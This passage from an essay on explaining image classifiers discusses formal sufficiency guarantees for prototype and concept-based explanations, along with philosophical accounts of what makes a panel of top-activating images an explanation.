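| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Cats and dogs (Oxford Pet) | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Flowers (Oxford Flowers) | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Birds (CUB200) | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Ten prototypes were enough on average only for handwritten digits. For CIFAR-100, a guarantee required most of the network's roughly 1,000 prototypes. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the usual ProtoPNet explanations for these networks are misleading. This goes too far, because their method allows for any combination of activations within the limits, including ones that no image could produce. A set of ten prototypes that fails the check may still be sufficient for every image, even though the method can't prove it.

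Explanations of wrong answers needed more prototypes, perhaps because the leading classes often had similar scores. Soria and colleagues suggest using the length of an explanation as a sign of uncertainty.

The size of an explanation also depends on the network's design. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other prototype networks, including PIP-Net. Explanations for PIP-Net needed an average of 18 prototypes for birds, 30 for cats and dogs, and 103 for flowers, using the most compact method for each. In this network, each class depends on only a few prototypes, no weight is negative and no activation can exceed 1, so there is less uncertainty about what the explanation omits. A set of 18 image patches comes with a proof and is not much larger than a typical panel of nine or ten.

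The distance methods can be slow. For birds, one took an average of 41 minutes per explanation with ProtoPNet, and both timed out with two other networks. Even with faster methods, a prototype is still a patch without a name. The proof guarantees that any image with the same activations gets the same answer, but users have to guess whether a patch counts as similar because of the beak, its colour or the background.

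### Proofs about named concepts

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) build explanations from words such as "harbour" and "forest". They use CLIP to turn captions containing each word into vectors and take the average as the concept's vector. One linear map translates a classifier's activations into CLIP's latent space, and another translates them back. The researchers can then erase concepts from a photograph's activations and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

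Their own erasure method reduces the score of each erased concept to zero, keeps the scores of the other concepts the same and otherwise changes the activations as little as possible. Suppose the vector for "airplane" is (1, 0), the vector for "sky" is (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph's activations are (3, 1). Its scores are 3 for "airplane" and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 for "sky". Erasing "airplane" sets the first activation to 0. To keep the score for "sky" at 2.6, the second activation has to rise from 1 to 3.25. When concepts overlap like this, erasure can produce activations unlike those of any real photograph, and the classifier's output may change for that reason alone.

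Let $b$ be a list with a 1 for each concept to keep and a 0 for each concept to erase, and let $g$ be the part of the network that turns activations into an answer. A set of concepts $S$ is sufficient for the answer $y$ on photograph $v$ if

$$\forall b:\; \bigwedge_{j \in S}(b_j = 1) \rightarrow g\big(\text{erase}(\Phi(v), b)\big) = y.$$

A concept-based abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts sufficient for the network's answer. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the answer. "Harbour" alone was sufficient for some photographs of ships, and "forest" for some photographs of deer.

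The guarantee is narrow because $\forall$ covers different erasures from a single photograph, whereas with prototypes it covers all possible images. Even if "harbour" is sufficient for one photograph of a ship, the network might give a different answer for another photograph with a harbour.

Checking the definition directly is impossible for realistic lists of concepts. With 300 concepts and 10 of them in $S$, there are $2^{290}$ combinations to test. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume monotonicity, which means that restoring an erased concept never changes the answer away from the original. Under this assumption, erasing every concept outside $S$ and running the last part of the network once is enough.

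The assumption often fails. If only "harbour" remains, the answer might be "ship", but restoring "wing" might change it to "airplane". To measure how often this happens, the researchers took widely applicable explanations and restored up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The answer stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of the checks, depending on the group of photographs. They consider this adequate support in a probabilistic sense. But a single changed answer shows that a set isn't sufficient, so many of their abductive explanations probably don't meet the formal definition.

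Contrastive explanations depend less on monotonicity. A single run shows whether erasing "harbour" and "bay" changes the answer. Canizales and colleagues prove that, even without assuming monotonicity, a contrastive explanation is correct if no smaller set within it also changes the answer. Testing every smaller set is easy for two concepts. For larger sets, two of their three search programs only try removing one concept at a time, so without monotonicity they could miss a smaller set that changes the answer.

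The researchers tested CLIP, ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on ordinary photographs and satellite images. A single photograph could have hundreds or thousands of explanations, but ten or fewer were enough to cover every image in most groups. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than longer ones. The amount of computation needed depended heavily on the erasure method. With LEACE, the searches found no abductive explanations within their limits for any of the four groups reported in detail.

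Some of the explanations are strange. For satellite images of crops, CLIP's common explanations included "fairy" and "coal". When CLIP mistook a sea or lake for a forest, one explanation was "smoke", "rat" and "duck". Canizales and colleagues interpret such cases as signs that the classifier relies on irrelevant information, and they could be right. But the vector for "fairy" might also overlap with some ordinary property of fields, and a proof about the vector can't establish that "fairy" is the right name for it.

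Translating activations into CLIP's latent space can introduce errors too. In one check on VGG-19, translating them into that space and back raised the measured strength of "wings" from 0.003 to 0.33 and lowered that of "horns" from 0.99 to 0.44, before any concept was erased.

The results also depend on the list of words. Canizales and colleagues began with about 13,000 common words and reduced them to between 150 and 300, because longer lists take too long to search. If erasing every word on the list leaves the answer unchanged, the empty set is sufficient by definition, which shows only that the list lacks something the network uses. They left such photographs out of their experiments, but the list can also be incomplete for the photographs they kept. If "hull" isn't on the list, erasing the other concepts may leave information about hulls in the activations. "Harbour is sufficient for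 ship" then means that harbour is sufficient together with the hull and anything else the list doesn't cover.

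## When does a picture count as an explanation?

A panel of maximally activating images could fail the formal test and still explain something. Most scientific explanations come without a proof. A geologist can explain a valley by the glacier that carved it without showing that every possible glacier would have carved the same valley.

Whether a picture counts as an explanation depends on what an explanation is, which philosophers disagree about. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues discuss a similar dispute about whether neural networks explain how the brain sees. They argue that the question is badly posed until people say what they mean by "explanation" and exactly what they want explained. Someone looking at a panel of maximally activating images may want to know what the unit responds to in general, why it responded to one photograph, or why the network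 gave its answer. The same panel may help with one of these questions and not the others.

### Deriving a response from a law

The best-known account comes from Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. Their first example is a thermometer in hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises, because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms too, and it expands more than glass does. This explanation combines facts about the situation with general laws about how glass and mercury expand. Together they entail that the mercury will drop and then rise:

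$$\frac{C_1, \dots, C_k \qquad L_1, \dots, L_r}{E}$$

The $C$s are the particular conditions, the $L$s are the laws, and $E$ describes what happened. Hempel and Oppenheim require that $E$ follow logically from the premises, that at least one general law be necessary for the derivation, and that the premises be true and testable in principle.

Suppose we want to explain why an airplane photograph has an activation of 9. A derivation might start from the law that every photograph of an airplane has an activation of at least 8 and the fact that this photograph shows an airplane. The panel shows nine photographs with high activations but contains neither premise, and viewers supply the law themselves. Such a law is usually false for real units. For instance, 72 Monarch images had an activation of zero on AlexNet's butterfly unit. A statistical law, such as "most airplanes activate this unit",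 would be more realistic, but Hempel and Oppenheim left explanations of that kind aside.

A true generalisation isn't necessarily a law. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of a school board whose members in 1964 all happened to be bald. Similarly, "All nine photographs in this panel show airplanes" can be true without implying anything about a tenth photograph.

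Hempel and Oppenheim also considered explanation by resemblance. W. S. Jevons had argued that we can explain shooting stars just by identifying them with pieces of a comet. Hempel and Oppenheim replied that this explains nothing unless we also assume laws about friction producing heat and light. Explaining a photograph's high activation by its resemblance to the panel likewise depends on an assumption, that images alike in some respect have similar activations, and the panel doesn't establish which respect.

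One part of Hempel and Oppenheim's account is more favourable to panels. They held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, so a fully adequate explanation could have served to predict the event. Panels do help people predict which photographs activate a unit. But predictive power is necessary and not sufficient for a full explanation, and Colaço and colleagues treat prediction and explanation as separate projects. Hempel and Oppenheim also say that an incomplete explanation may only indicate a correlation and suggest where to look next, and this describes panels fairly well.

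### Causes and mechanisms

Other philosophers dropped the requirement of a derivation and looked at probabilities. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarise one such account, on which $X$ explains $Y$ if

$$P(Y \mid X) \neq P(Y).$$

Suppose a collection has 50,000 photographs, 100 of which show airplanes, and only ten photographs, all of airplanes, activate a unit above 8. The probability of such an activation is 0.0002 for a random photograph and 0.1 for a photograph of an airplane, so "it shows an airplane" explains the activation by this standard. But if the same 100 photographs are also the only ones that show runways, "it shows a runway" explains it equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of ice cream sales, which are higher on days with shark attacks. Hot weather may cause both,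 but no amount of data about sales and attacks alone would reveal that.

Causal-mechanistic accounts avoid this problem by asking how the cause produces the effect. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation: A Mechanist Alternative*, argue that in many cases life scientists who look for an explanation are looking for the responsible mechanism. They don't extend this claim to all of biology or to all of science.

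Biologists often present mechanisms as pictures, and Perini (2005), in *Explanation in two dimensions*, asked what the pictures contribute. One example is a diagram of the enzyme complex that makes ATP, a molecule that cells use for energy. The complex has three identical subunits, each in a different state. A subunit in the "loose" state picks up the raw materials, one in the "tight" state holds them so closely that they combine into ATP, and one in the "open" state releases the ATP. All three change state together, and only when energy is available. The diagram has a different curved shape for each state, arrows for the changes, and the names of chemicals where they enter or leave.

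According to Perini, a diagram is made up of separate characters with definite meanings, like a sentence, but their arrangement in two dimensions also has a meaning. Anyone could translate the diagram into words, or use the same characters to draw a rival hypothesis in which all three subunits are loose at once and then all tight. A more pictorial image, such as an electron micrograph, doesn't divide into characters like this.

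Perini argues that even if words could do the same job, biologists have reason to draw diagrams, partly because some information is much easier to take in that way. Diagrams also suit explanations that account for what a system can do by what its parts can do and how they work together. Jones (2014) attributes to Bechtel and Abrahamsen the related view that diagrams represent mechanisms relatively directly.

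A panel of photographs has almost none of this structure. The distance between an airplane and a hangar in a photograph represents a distance at the airport, but nothing in the photograph represents a part of the network. At most, a photograph's position in the grid represents its rank. Adding boxes and arrows to the panel wouldn't help unless they stood for something. In *Diagrams in biology*, Perini (2013) criticises earlier studies for identifying diagrams by their spare appearance, without a theory of how diagrams represent things.

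A diagram of the toy unit that responded to both airplanes and hospital beds would provide information that can't be inferred from the unit's top images. It would have boxes for three earlier units, which detect wings, bed frames and white surfaces, and arrows from them to the toy unit labelled with the weights 2, 1 and 1. Anyone could use it to calculate the toy unit's activation from those of the earlier units. They could also work out that deleting the wing detector would lower the toy unit's activation for an airplane from 9 to 1 and leave its activation for a bed unchanged.

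Panels can still be useful as labels in a diagram. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a finding that GoogLeNet had learned to detect windows, wheels and car bodies as steps in detecting cars. In a diagram of this process, a panel next to each box would help readers see what that part detects, much as the chemical names do in Perini's example. The arrows would show how the parts produce the response.

Some explanations don't need a mechanism. Jones describes topological explanations, which derive a fact from how a system is connected. For example, information about airplanes can bypass a whitened layer in ResNet-18 because shortcuts run around it, and a diagram of the connections explains this without any photographs.

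### Who is asking, and what for?

Pragmatists see an explanation as an answer to a question somebody has asked. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), which applies the philosophy of explanation to AI, says they hold that no explanation is ideal in every context and that the context determines which statements serve the purpose.

The account most favourable to panels is Sokol and Flach's, which distinguishes knowing how to use something from knowing how it works. Their example is a light switch. A person can operate it knowing only that flipping it lights the bulb, but knowing that the switch closes a circuit, and that the current heats a filament, also helps them understand other circuits. A panel can provide the first sort of understanding. An archivist who wants to use a unit to find airplane photographs may need to know only that airplanes usually activate it. An engineer who wants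 to know why the network mistakes warplanes for airliners needs something closer to an account of how the network works.

Pictures of units have also answered practical questions. Zeiler and Fergus used them to improve a network's early layers, and the pictures were a good answer to, roughly, "what is wrong with these filters?" When a unit responds to a pattern that has no ordinary name, examples may be the best available way to explain what it responds to.

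Hempel and Oppenheim would probably call that answer a description, since they associate explanation with "why" and description with "what". The distinction isn't always sharp. Colaço and colleagues say a model can contain some explanatory information without being a complete explanation, just as a tendency to eat ultra-processed food partly explains someone's weight. If the airplane in a photograph caused a high activation, "the unit responds to airplanes" partly explains that activation, though it omits every step in between.

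Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more critical of description for its own sake. They compare listing all the features in a network to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. But they accept that sciences often begin by cataloguing and that the catalogue may later support a theory.

On a pragmatic view, a person's purpose can determine which question needs an answer, but it can't make a false answer true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model does. The paper argues that a check on an explanation is worthless unless it could refute the explanation. An archivist's satisfaction with a panel is not such a check. In Colin and colleagues' experiment,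 people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the network for which their predictions were worst.

### Explanation or summary statistic?

Chen and colleagues complain that many so-called explanations are "summary statistics of performance", such as general trends in when a unit activates, and do not explain the model's calculations. They point out that even if a unit activates whenever a concept is present, most of the network's information about that concept may be elsewhere.

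A panel of top images fits this description. Like a list of the ten tallest people in a city, it shows which items in a sample have the highest values, but not the calculation that produced those values. The same is true of the panels Chen and colleagues made for their whitened axes. They present this as a trade-off, because fully explaining each computation would require more constraints on the network, while concept whitening gives a more general kind of explanation and leaves the network more flexible.

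It isn't necessarily a fault for an explanation to be a summary statistic. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accepts a proposal by Bordt and colleagues to treat explanations openly as descriptive statistics of a function, but only for questions about what can be observed, such as which photographs have high activations. Many claims about networks concern what would happen if someone changed a component. One example is "this unit lets the network recognise airplanes", which no description of activations alone can establish.

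The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of the brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons. An explanation method can make a similar mistake by finding a plausible explanation in a neural network known to contain no relevant mechanism. A search for top images runs this risk because it always finds nine images, even in a network with random weights. Some of these nine-image panels may look coherent, since ResNet-50's units scored above 50% on the Machine Interpretability Score before any training. Panels from an untrained copy of the network would therefore be a useful comparison.

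A more serious problem is that several explanations can fit the same evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation $e$ as a simple model that answers questions about the network, and measures its average error:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{true answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big].$$

Here $\mu$ describes which questions $q$ people ask and how often, and $D$ measures how far apart two answers are. If several explanations share the lowest error, we cannot use the evidence to choose between them.

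Suppose the nine photographs that most activate a unit all show airplanes on runways. If we test explanations only on these nine, "airplanes", "runways" and "airplanes or hospital beds" all correctly predict that each photograph activates the unit. Suppose we then test an empty runway, which doesn't activate the unit, and a hospital bed, which does. "Runways" is wrong about both, "airplanes" is wrong only about the hospital bed, and "airplanes or hospital beds" is right about all eleven images.

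The research project Explainable Intelligent Systems points out in an essay that researchers keep adjusting their methods for making synthetic images until the images make sense to people. The images therefore can't test whether units have meanings that people can understand, and at best they show a unit's most intelligible facet. Like Geirhos and colleagues, the project recommends using such images for exploration, not confirmation. Natural top images leave less room for adjustment, although researchers still choose the collection, the scoring rule and the number of images.

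Even an accurate explanation of a unit may not explain anything about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes describing what a model does from revealing the causes at work in what it models. If the unnamed axis in Chen and colleagues' skin-lesion network does respond to irregular borders, that is a fact about the network and doesn't explain why melanomas have irregular borders.

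### Four criteria for a mechanistic explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it by four criteria that an explanation must meet. It must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network itself and not a larger system, such as a chatbot with its prompts and tools. It must be ontic, meaning it refers to real things inside the network. In their example, "the pen fell because the aether pushed it" fails this criterion because the aether doesn't exist. It must be causal-mechanistic, meaning it traces the process step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it contains tungsten" fails this one because it refers to real atoms but gives no steps. Finally, it must be falsifiable, meaning people can derive testable predictions from it.

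They aim to match the explanation they believe a trained network already contains in its computations, and they call the degree of match explanatory faithfulness. If $s_i$ is the values an explanation gives for layer $i$, and $x_i$ is the network's actual activations there, the explanation is faithful over some range of inputs to the extent that $s_i$ is close to $x_i$ at every layer. Behavioural faithfulness is weaker and requires only the same final outputs.

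For example, suppose a network adds two numbers and then doubles the result. Given 3 and 1, it computes 4 and then 8. Suppose someone explains the network as doubling each number and then adding them. That procedure also gives 8, but its intermediate values are 6 and 2, so the explanation is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't assess image panels. The closest method they consider is clustering, which groups inputs or activations and uses each group as a rough guide to what the network does. They judge clustering to be falsifiable but not causal-mechanistic. The table shows how their criteria apply to three versions of a panel for an "airplane" unit.

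| Explanation | Model-level | Ontic | Causal-mechanistic | Falsifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine photographs alone | Yes | Yes, for the unit and its activations | No | Hardly, since only a missed higher-scoring photograph could refute it |
| Photographs with the caption "detects airplanes" | Yes | Only if the unit really represents airplanes | No | Yes |
| Photographs, caption and an intervention | Yes | Better supported | In part | Yes |

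Adding a caption does the most to make a picture falsifiable, because the caption also applies to photographs outside the panel. Causal evidence comes mainly from interventions. In the airport example from the first section, covering parts of the photograph showed that the terminal roof caused most of the activation, and deleting the unit showed that it contributed little to the answer. These results refute the natural reading of the panel for this photograph. But they leave out every step between the roof's pixels and the unit, so they don't meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement of a causal chain without gaps.

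For the ontic criterion, it matters whether the unit represents airplanes or merely tends to be active when they are present. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests of this from Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and changing the activations must be able to make the network misrepresent the property. A panel is weak evidence on the first test and no evidence on the other two. Bau and colleagues removed units from VGG-16, which bears on the second test. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues came close to the third test when they forced a "within range" unit to 1 and their robots became more likely to try to tag an opponent.

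Explanatory faithfulness is harder to apply, because a panel has no intermediate values to compare with the network's. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, whose authors include Ayonrinde, offer a version that applies more directly. They keep the earlier definition but doubt that layers are always the right parts to compare, since one computation can extend over several layers. They therefore ask whether someone could rebuild each part's function from its description. If $f$ is the true function and $\hat{f}$ is the rebuilt one, their condition is

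$$d(f, \hat{f}) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $d$ measures the error on whatever inputs matter and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error that the user will accept. Describing a unit as "a mathematical function" would be true but useless, because nobody could rebuild the unit from it.

Let $d$ be the largest error on any photograph in a collection. The two toy units had the same top images, but a typical photograph of a hospital bed produced an activation of 0 in one and 6.5 in the other. Anyone working only from the panel would rebuild the same function for both units, so $d$ would be at least 3.25 for one of them. If the user cares only about photographs without hospital beds, a much smaller $\varepsilon$ may be achievable. Whether the panel is faithful enough therefore depends partly on how it is used. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on people's goals and the concepts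 they already have.

Meeting the four criteria isn't enough to make an explanation good. A complete record of the network's arithmetic for one photograph refers to real activations, traces every step and is easy to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and describe it as a formal proof of the output, but they say it is usually neither concise nor illuminating. They therefore rank valid explanations by further virtues, including simplicity and success on new data. They also don't dismiss methods that fail the criteria. Concept-based methods aren't causal-mechanistic in their view, but may still be useful in practice or as a starting point for mechanistic work. A panel of maximally activating images could be useful in the same ways.

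*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies directly to Ayonrinde and Jaburi. It accepts simplicity and similar virtues as reasons to prefer one explanation, but argues that they don't always narrow the choice to one. Earlier researchers had found many incompatible circuits, or groups of connected parts, that were both faithful and minimal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves begin with two teams' inconsistent mechanistic explanations of the same model, but argue that each neural network has a unique underlying explanation. The reply says that researchers need evidence that singles out this explanation if they want to recover it, without denying that it exists.

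Interventions don't always show which units a network uses. Suppose a network answers "airliner" if either of two units is active, and both are active for a photograph. Deleting either unit alone leaves the answer unchanged, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time might conclude that the network uses neither. Deleting both changes the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more varied interventions, although researchers may not know in advance which ones will distinguish between the possible explanations.

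The paper also argues that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. People are free to choose the questions, the permitted kinds of explanation and the measure of error. Once they have chosen, the network determines which explanation does best, so an archivist and an engineer who choose differently may end up with different explanations.
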